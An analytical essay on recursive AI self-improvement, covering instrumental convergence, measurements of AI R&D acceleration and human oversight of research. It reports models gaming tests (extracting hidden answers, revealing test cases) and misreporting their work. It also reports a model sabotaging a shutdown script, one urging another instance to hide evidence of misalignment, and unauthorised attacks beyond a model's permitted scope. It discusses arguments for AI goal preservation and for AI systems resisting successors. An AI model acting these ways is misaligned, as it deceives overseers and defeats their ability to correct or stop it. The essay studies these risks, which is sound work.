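People who worry that an AI might "optimise its own goals" could mean an assigned, an accidental or a chosen goal. These have different causes and call for different remedies. Karpathy's autoresearch agent, which runs overnight to try to improve how well a small model predicts text, can illustrate all three.

Karpathy assigned the agent its goal, a better score on a test. If the agent raised the score by training the model on the test itself, it would still be pursuing the goal he wrote down, and the fault would be in the goal. The law professor Peter Salib gives a real example from video games in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). Designers penalised AI players for getting killed, and some players learned to crash the game when they were about to lose. Developers can rewrite such a goal once they notice the problem.

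Training can also instil a goal that nobody intended. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI learned to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, keys were always scarce during training, and the researchers rewarded the AI only for opening chests. When they put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. The reward was correct, but the AI had learned to pursue keys, which had only been a means of earning it. Salib compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left them caring about food and sex, even after Darwin explained where these desires came from. A model trained on thousands of scored research tasks might likewise end up pursuing high scores wherever it can get them. Rewriting one instruction wouldn't remove that tendency, and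 nobody can yet reliably find such a goal by examining a model's weights.

Finally, a system might choose a new goal for itself. The autoresearch agent would do this if it stopped trying to improve Karpathy's score because it judged another project more worthwhile. Choosing the next experiment doesn't count, because the experiment is still meant to improve the assigned score. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes reasons an AI might change even its final goals. For example, it might make keeping its promises a final goal so that partners who could inspect its goals would trust it. People do something like this when they decide to have a child, knowing they will come to value the child for its own sake.

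The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, a technology ethics institute, doubts that the promise example makes sense. He suspects that the AI would only appear to change its goals while keeping the old ones. He adds that if final goals are so easy to change, arguments that assume stable goals become weaker. No published experiment has clearly shown an AI system replacing its final goal with one it chose, so the existing evidence concerns goals that developers wrote badly or instilled by accident.

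### Why very different goals might lead to the same behaviour

An unintended goal may lead to harmful behaviour even if the goal itself seems harmless, such as collecting keys. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that this could happen because certain means are useful for almost any end. Bostrom developed this argument into the "instrumental convergence thesis" and combined it with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both theses are right, people can predict some of what a very capable AI would do without knowing its final goal.

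Staying switched on is the simplest case. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, points out that a chess robot can't play chess while it is off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stop people from turning it off. This follows only if the goal extends beyond shutdown, since an agent that has already finished its task loses nothing by being turned off. Bostrom adds that a particular piece of software may not need to survive, since another copy with the same goal could carry on.

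He considers it more basic for an AI to keep its final goals. An AI that lets someone change them will probably do less to achieve its present goals in future. This would matter a great deal in recursive self-improvement, because each round of training could change the goals.

A system that pursues its own goals may have reason to improve itself, but how much depends on its goals and situation. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) argues that a system that learns more efficiently will perform better afterwards, and so will treat any barrier to improving itself as a problem to solve. Bostrom is more cautious, because extra intelligence takes time and effort to gain, and an agent that can get good advice may not need it. He mentions the sea squirt, which needs less of its brain once it stops moving. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part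 of its own brain. An AI agent with an hour to fix a software bug would also be foolish to spend it redesigning itself. The incentive is strongest for an AI with open-ended goals and a real chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

Resources are useful for most goals too, and even a modest goal may not limit how many an AI could use. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make exactly 32 paper clips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to check the count. But he assumes that checking doesn't require the AI to give up anything it cares about. He also notes that rivals may already own the resources, and that the argument becomes much harder to apply when several powerful AIs compete.

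The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him, but he doesn't try to get it, because the attempt would take up his time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would deliver it later if it stopped to make itself smarter.

Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory. He imagined a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and calculated which choices those desires would make rational. The agent tended to favour choices that left less to chance, preserved its desires or gave it more choices later. He found no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

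This counts against the claim that almost any conceivable goal is dangerous. But companies don't pick their models' goals at random. Gallow accepts that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary, though he sets this aside for the sake of argument. Companies train agents to finish tasks, and most tasks remain unfinished if someone switches the agent off halfway through. Trained goals should therefore be less bizarre than random ones, but they may give an agent more reason to keep running.

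Even an agent that cares only about finishing its task will resist people only if that improves its chances. Suppose it has a 95% chance of finishing once it can proceed, and gets permission 80% of the time when it asks, so its chance of finishing if it asks is 76%. If it goes ahead without asking and monitors stop it 10% of the time, its chance is 85.5%, so not asking is better. If the monitors stop it 30% of the time, its chance falls to 66.5%, and asking is better. If its goal is instead to finish the task with permission, asking is better however weak the monitoring is.

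Omohundro allowed for such cases by defining his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Sienicki and Sienicki similarly conclude that resources and continued operation may be useful to an AI under some constraints, but this doesn't mean that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

### Cheating on tests

The best evidence that AI systems pursue unintended ends comes from cheating. In 2025, METR tested OpenAI's model o3 on a set of AI research problems and found that it cheated in about 30% of attempts. In one attempt, o3 was supposed to write a fast program for a calculation, but it instead found the answer the scoring software had already computed and returned that.

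A year later, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests for its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

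METR could not get a reliable measurement because so much depended on how it treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The lowest estimate would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR writes that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

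Cheating is a particular problem for a feedback loop that uses scores to select improvements. Suppose an agent tries 500 changes to a training program, and the loop keeps every change that raises the score. If 30 of the changes are real improvements and 10 exploit a flaw in the test, a quarter of the apparent successes make the model no better. If the tricks raise the score by more than the real improvements do, most of the measured progress may be false. The loop would then appear to speed up when the quality of the research had hardly changed.

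None of this requires a goal that lasts beyond the test. The model may be pursuing a high score on the current task, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A model would provide better evidence of a stable long-term goal if it accepted worse scores now to achieve a later outcome, did so across unrelated tasks, and continued after developers trained it to stop.

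METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice systematic power-seeking or a model that only pretended to share its developers' aims. But METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

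A 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, came closer to Omohundro's chess robot. The researchers gave o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that a script would shut down the computer before it finished. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. But researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared when they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. This suggests that o3 was trying to complete its task, and that its own survival mattered only as a means to that.

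### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of its authority

OpenAI had planned to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. The coverage gives no failure rates, so people outside OpenAI can't tell how much worse the model was than its predecessor.

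The same model had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. This is a practical form of Omohundro's problem. Customers want an agent that finds another way when a program crashes or a website is down. If training rewards such persistence, the agent may also find a way around limits on what it is permitted to do.

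Britain's AI Security Institute saw this behaviour in an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulations where the model could attack a target by planting malicious code in software that other people relied on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack without authorisation in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, the model reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

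Those runs are stronger evidence than most of the cheating because misunderstood instructions can't explain them. But OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. The attacks were also a way of completing the assigned task, so they aren't evidence of any further aim.

OpenAI plans to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the problems and train the model with rewards for correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The training might teach the model to stay within its limits. But a score for obedience can be flawed like any other score, and the model might instead learn to exceed its limits only where the test doesn't check.

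### Would an AI want a more capable successor?

If an AI system had stable goals of its own, they might slow the loop down. Salib argues that such a system would face the same risk from its successor that people face from AI. A more capable successor with different goals could take its resources or destroy it. When he writes that an AI would "fear" this, he means only that it would act as if it did.

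Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips. It learns to make them by bending wire, and ends up valuing the bending itself. It then builds a successor and gives it the same reward. The successor discovers that casting metal is faster and ends up valuing casting. The developers would count this as progress, but the first AI would see it as a waste of wire that could have been bent. The first AI can't copy its real goal across, because that goal is spread over billions of weights, which it can't interpret any better than people can. Retraining the first AI carries the same risk, and as Salib points out, the retrained version would not want to change back.

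Salib argues that what happens depends on the order in which AI systems become able to improve themselves, to recognise this danger, and to align a successor with their own goals. The six possible orders lead to three outcomes.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Recognising the danger comes first | Waits until it can align a successor |
| Self-improvement, then recognising the danger, then alignment | Improves itself for a while, then pauses |
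| Alignment comes first, or second after self-improvement | Improves itself without pausing |

Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest and solving alignment is hardest. He therefore predicts that progress would level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems get to decide. Omohundro noticed the same risk in 2008, but expected a system to study itself carefully and then go ahead with improving itself. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, also predicts that AIs that can improve themselves probably will.

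The brake Salib describes works only if AI systems can control whether a successor is trained, and at present companies decide that. A model that objected could refuse to help or deliberately do bad research, but the company could give the work to another model. Salib replies that AI systems might cooperate to resist, since some results in game theory suggest that they could solve cooperation problems more easily than people can. Their resistance would slow the loop, but only because they had taken control of it from the company.

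Some improvements carry little risk for an AI's goals. Faster chips, better code for running a model, and running more copies all leave its weights unchanged. Salib replies that an AI that wants to bend as much metal as possible *itself* would see its copies as competitors, and that a much faster version might develop different priorities. His argument is stronger for new training, which can change goals directly. But it applies only to systems that care what happens after their current task, and the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Astra don't show that either model does.

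*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions the danger that RSI could let a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it. The AI would need a way to influence its successors' goals. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found a surprisingly easy way for one model to influence another. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect generally failed when the two models were built from different base models.

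The experiment shows that a model can pass on a preference without understanding its own weights, although a preference for owls is much simpler than a plan for the future, and the researchers arranged the transfer themselves. If AI systems became good at passing on their preferences, they could build successors that shared their goals, and Salib's brake would disappear. People would then find it harder to correct those goals, since each generation would pass them on to the next.

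### Firms, states and Drexler's services

Organizations were improving tools to serve their own goals long before AI. A mining company tries to stay in business, buys land and machinery, improves its engines and resists rules that would cost it money. When Parliament debated the 1842 ban on women and young children working in the mines, Lord Londonderry and other coal owners in the House of Lords fought the bill and weakened it. States that compete for military power similarly improve their weapons. Markets reward firms that cut costs, which steers technology in a direction that no single person chose, even though nobody wrote down a goal for the market.

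Earlier loops already contained organisations that pursued their own ends and resisted correction, but these organisations had to act through people. A miner could refuse to work, an engineer could resign, and a clerk could tell a journalist what the company was doing. Companies can limit such resistance but seldom remove it. Fully autonomous RSI would have no employees inside the loop, so anyone who wanted to correct it would have to do so from outside.

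The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether automated AI research needs any system with broad goals. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes AI as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task. One service might propose changes to a model, another prepare training data, and others run the training and test the result. Each would receive its inputs and a budget, deliver its output and stop. The improved model could then power better services, including ones that develop new services. Research could become fully automated and very fast without any component having the goal of improving itself or steering the whole. People could inspect the results between steps and choose what to request next.

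Karpathy's autoresearch resembles one of these services, since each experiment has a fixed budget and a single score. But commercial pressure favours less bounded systems. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay that systems that choose their own data and experiments will outperform passive tools, so people will keep turning tools into agents. OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle complex tasks with less human help, which fits his prediction. Dividing the work also does less to contain a problem if one model provides all the services, because the model that tests the code may share the blind spots and unintended goals of the model that wrote it. Agents also don't always follow instructions to stay within a task. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test.

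Drexler's model is one way companies could organise AI research, though competition may lead them to organise it differently. The model still shows that acceleration and goal-directedness are separate. Jones's equation has no term for goals, so a collection of bounded services could in principle pass the acceleration test while people still chose every project.

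## Do the measurements show a loop that sustains its own acceleration?

AI passes the acceleration test only if progress keeps speeding up while outside inputs are held fixed. No leading AI company has held those inputs fixed, since they all keep hiring people and buying chips. Economists therefore have to infer the answer from the strength of each link in the loop. Cunningham and colleagues did this in September 2026, and their result was below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. In November, METR published evidence from inside Anthropic that progress there had nearly doubled in speed.

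### Three links in the loop

Better algorithms make a model more capable, a more capable model adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues define research effort as a combination of human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments. In their model, acceleration is self-sustaining if:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

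The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% rise in research effort. In Jones's notation it equals λ ÷ β, so it accounts for both duplicated work and ideas getting harder to find. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, economists can estimate the return by dividing that rate by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff and chips have both grown roughly threefold a year, so they get a return of 1.

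Calculating the third term requires a scale for capability. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from scores on many tests. A single test is useful for only a few years, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer almost all of them correctly. Epoch estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that never took the same test. In Epoch's data, models trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher. If each point represents the same proportional gain in capability, and doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling compute, the third term is about 6.5.

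There is almost no evidence on the middle term, which is how much research effort rises with each point on the index. But with the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for growth to speed up. When algorithms become 15% more efficient, a model's score rises by about one point. The next ideas are then harder to find, and with a return of 1, the company needs 15% more research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. Growth speeds up if the better model adds more than that and slows down if it adds less.

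### A fourfold gain over 16 points

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the middle term from the growth in AI's usefulness to engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies disagreed about whether AI made engineers more productive at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff thought it made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point. The three terms multiply to 0.56, a little over half the value at which the loop would sustain its own acceleration. To reach that threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than tenfold.

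The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 survey described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced on the same kinds of projects without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much.

Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question meant. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI, well below Anthropic's figure.

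Even if the fourfold figure is accurate, it overstates the rise in research effort, because research also needs compute. A 2024 estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a leading model. If labour makes up a third of research effort, four times as much labour raises the total by only about 60%, or 3% per point. The loop would then have about a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain its own acceleration.

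Other weaknesses in the calculation could make the estimate too low. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase. For example, if the productivity gain had risen from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, each of those points would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. The survey also asked about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

The result is even more sensitive to the first term. Cunningham and colleagues list three estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The table shows what each implies if research effort triples every year.

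| Growth in efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Main training phase | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | Whole process of making a model | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | Whole process, in a newer estimate | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% per point would be enough for the loop to pass the test. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort now grows tenfold a year as well, the return to research falls back to 1 and the threshold rises back to 15%.

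Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors, call the calibration "very loose" in their METR research note and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Plausible values put the loop anywhere from a fifth of the required strength to slightly above it, so the calculation is most useful for showing which numbers matter.

### What happens when AI does all the research

In the 2025 Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied a simpler case, in which AI does all the work of improving AI software. As in the derivation of the exponent 1 + λ − β, each doubling of efficiency would double the number of AI researchers. The second and third terms would multiply to 1, so only the return to research would matter.

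Eth and Davidson's estimates from past software progress imply that a fixed human staff would improve software at a falling percentage rate, but they concluded that a growing supply of AI researchers could overcome these diminishing returns. This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 for the return to research, the point at which fully automated research would neither speed up nor slow down. Their loop falls short mainly because today's models do much less than all of the research. Full automation would remove that weakness, but a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold back the AI researchers.

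An April 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, by Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, considers several technologies that improve one another. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6% and chip research by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. Neither technology would accelerate alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, research on each speeds up by 1.1%, so together they accelerate. For more complicated networks, the paper puts all the effects in a matrix and calculates its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the whole network. The network accelerates if this value exceeds 1.

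Estimates for software alone can miss an acceleration in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues add loops in which better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. In their simplest version, the loops' strengths add together, so if software contributed 0.56, the economic loops would have to contribute at least 0.44 for the total to reach 1. They haven't estimated the economic contribution, because that requires five more elasticities, including how much economic output rises when models improve.

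The same mathematics applies to companies that learn from one another. Burtsev shows that improvements can build on one another across an industry even if each company's own loop is too weak to achieve this alone. A measurement from one company may therefore understate the strength of the industry's loop.

### Better algorithms may need more compute

These calculations treat better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable. They therefore assume that an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a small model will also halve it for a large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found it false for some of the most important advances.

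Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and used estimates from other studies for other innovations. Together, these innovations explained a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so tests on small models hardly detect it.

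According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team found that efficiency in the main training phase grew about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of what looked like progress in algorithms therefore came from companies buying more chips, which matters for the acceleration test because that test holds compute fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

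C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The formula multiplies T by the smaller of A and T. Suppose T stays at 100. If A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to a million, capability stays at 10,000, because the company needs more chips to use the better algorithms.

Past progress may be a weaker guide to the future than this suggests. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that worked best at large scale. If they had only a fixed number of chips, they might find better ways to use small training runs, as university laboratories already do. AI researchers could have the same incentive. Gundlach's findings are good evidence that progress would not continue at past rates on fixed compute, but they don't show that it would stop.

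### Faster progress in work that computers can check

The loop only needs models that are good at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish a narrow acceleration, in abilities useful for AI research, from a broad one that also covers abilities the rest of the economy needs. They think the narrow one is more likely in the near term, because models improve fastest at work a computer can check.

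Such abilities have grown quickly on one of Anthropic's internal tests. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

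The Remote Labor Index covers more varied work, with complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Import AI (2026), Clark's newsletter, reports that the success rate of AI systems rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Broad ability is improving too, but they still failed about five projects out of six.

A narrow acceleration could also run out. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure depends on how much room for improvement the original program left, and that it doesn't mean real training runs became that much faster. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, using the chip better can at most double the program's speed. Improving one step of training also helps less once the other steps use most of the compute.

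METR researchers measured this kind of slowdown in July 2026. They had AI agents compete with people at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They estimated from interviews with contributors that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. The test covered a single task, the plotted results came from one run, and newer agents might keep improving for longer. The result still suggests that a company can't turn more AI labour into better algorithms indefinitely.

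Patel expects a better outcome for AI research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics and programming contests, where models can practise thousands of times and check their answers. Within a few years, models went from worse than most people at such tasks to better than the best people. The comparison is more apt for work that can be tested quickly and cheaply, such as making code faster, than for training methods that help only very large models.

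Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a narrow acceleration could become a broad one. An AI searching for higher test scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while people use it. Either discovery would help with messy jobs too.

### Company claims and the pace of progress up to September

If AI were strongly accelerating its own development, the effect should eventually appear in the pace of progress. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling about every four months in 2026, compared with every seven months earlier. But in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that reports safety tests of the model, Anthropic found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which was the company's threshold for concern. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards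 Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic also estimated in the card that AI was speeding up its work by at least 1.5 times.

The Epoch index for the industry as a whole shows less sign of a change. Epoch said in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Older trends in compute and algorithms are enough to explain this rise. By the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, growing training compute four- to fivefold a year adds nine or ten points, and a threefold improvement in algorithms adds about seven. AI may still be contributing to the steady rise, since progress might have slowed without it if ideas are getting harder to find.

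The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. The calculation above that treats labour as a third of research effort gives a similar answer, about five times. Noahpinion summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Each increase in capability also produces a smaller speed-up than the last, while further acceleration requires rapidly growing amounts of money and compute. When Naam wrote in September, he saw no acceleration in progress.

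Findings by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support Naam's argument about diminishing returns. They found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress required more resources than the one before. Bloom and his co-authors found the same pattern for computer chips. Naam's last reason is the most vulnerable to new data, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

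### METR's figures from inside Anthropic

METR published new data on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying test scores, training compute, staffing and employee surveys at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. Unlike outside researchers, the team had scores for Anthropic's unreleased models.

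The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

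According to figures from Cunningham and colleagues, compute normally provides more than half of each year's points. If compute grew as before and the extra speed came entirely from algorithms, algorithms would have had to improve about three times as fast as usual, rather than 1.9 times, to produce METR's result.

The estimate depends heavily on which models and tests the researchers include. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. METR also used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and many of the tests used tasks with clear answers. The result is therefore better evidence of narrow acceleration than of broad acceleration.

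Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its researchers had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report with the company's own analysis in the following weeks.

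People also disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when overall capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

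None of these thresholds tests whether the loop sustains its own acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout the period, even if it grew no faster than before. An AI tool that doubled research speed once and never improved again could also produce a result like METR's. The successive estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 don't establish that the pace is still rising, because the last increase came partly from adding unreleased models to the data.

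METR's survey figures suggest that the loop has become stronger. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By the method of Cunningham and colleagues, a doubling passes the threshold if the new model is less than four or five points ahead of Mythos 5, or less than about one and a half points ahead if labour is only a third of research effort. But the productivity figures come from informal polls and share the weaknesses of the fourfold survey.

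METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That makes Naam's claim of no acceleration out of date for Anthropic, but it doesn't refute his argument about diminishing returns, because they could take longer to appear.

### Why a year of data can't settle the question

Even a precise measurement of today's loop would leave its long-term path open. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows this for growth to infinity in finite time. Suppose progress is continuous and capability A grows at a speed f(A). The time needed to reach infinity from a starting level A₀ is:

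t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A small gain in capability, dA, takes a time of dA ÷ f(A), and the integral adds up these times. If the total is finite, capability reaches infinity within that time. If f(A) = A, every doubling takes the same time, so the total is infinite. If f(A) = A² and capability starts at 1, the first doubling takes half a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total is one year.

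The answer depends on the whole path, so measurements from one part of it can mislead in either direction. Suppose one loop follows f(A) = A² until capability reaches 1,000, then hits a bottleneck and grows exponentially. Someone extrapolating from early measurements would predict infinite capability within the year, but the loop would never reach it. Suppose another loop grows exponentially, with f(A) = A, until capability reaches 1,000 after about seven years. If AI then takes over the last human task and the loop starts to follow f(A) = A² ÷ 1,000, capability becomes infinite one year later, and nothing in the first seven years of measurements would have indicated the change.

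A result in 2026 therefore can't confirm or rule out an intelligence explosion, whichever side of the threshold it falls on. Burtsev adds that a loop that has only just become self-amplifying looks much like ordinary rapid progress. He recommends measuring, over successive development cycles, how much each improvement helps later research and how quickly that research gets harder.

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could publish without revealing their methods, including how much they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI for research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They would also like a randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to productivity. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their results. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain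 per point was rising towards the threshold.

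## How far do people still guide AI research?

People can still make the important decisions in a research project when AI does most of the work. For example, a researcher might choose the problem, set the budget and decide what would count as success before an agent writes all the code for a new training method. METR's estimate of how much AI has accelerated Anthropic therefore doesn't show who directed the research.

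Suppose a company wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations. Someone has to choose this problem over others, design experiments, write the code, run it, judge the results, decide how many chips to give the best idea, and decide whether to release the finished model. The table shows roughly how AI and people divided these steps at Anthropic and OpenAI by autumn 2026.

| Step | What AI does | What people do |
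|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | Little, apart from suggesting ideas | Set the priorities |
| Design experiments | Designs them when the goal and the score are fixed | Design or redirect the more open-ended ones |
| Write code | Writes most of it | Direct and review it |
| Run experiments | Starts, watches and repairs runs | Step in when agents go wrong |
| Judge results | Analyses data and criticises drafts | Decide which results to trust and pursue |
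| Allocate compute | Spends the budget it receives | Set budgets and move chips between projects |
| Release a model | Runs some of the tests | Release, delay or shelve it |

Nearly all the evidence behind this table comes from the two companies, which choose what to publish about themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says public information on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

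### Writing and running the code

People have handed over more of the coding to AI than of any other step. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company accepted into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

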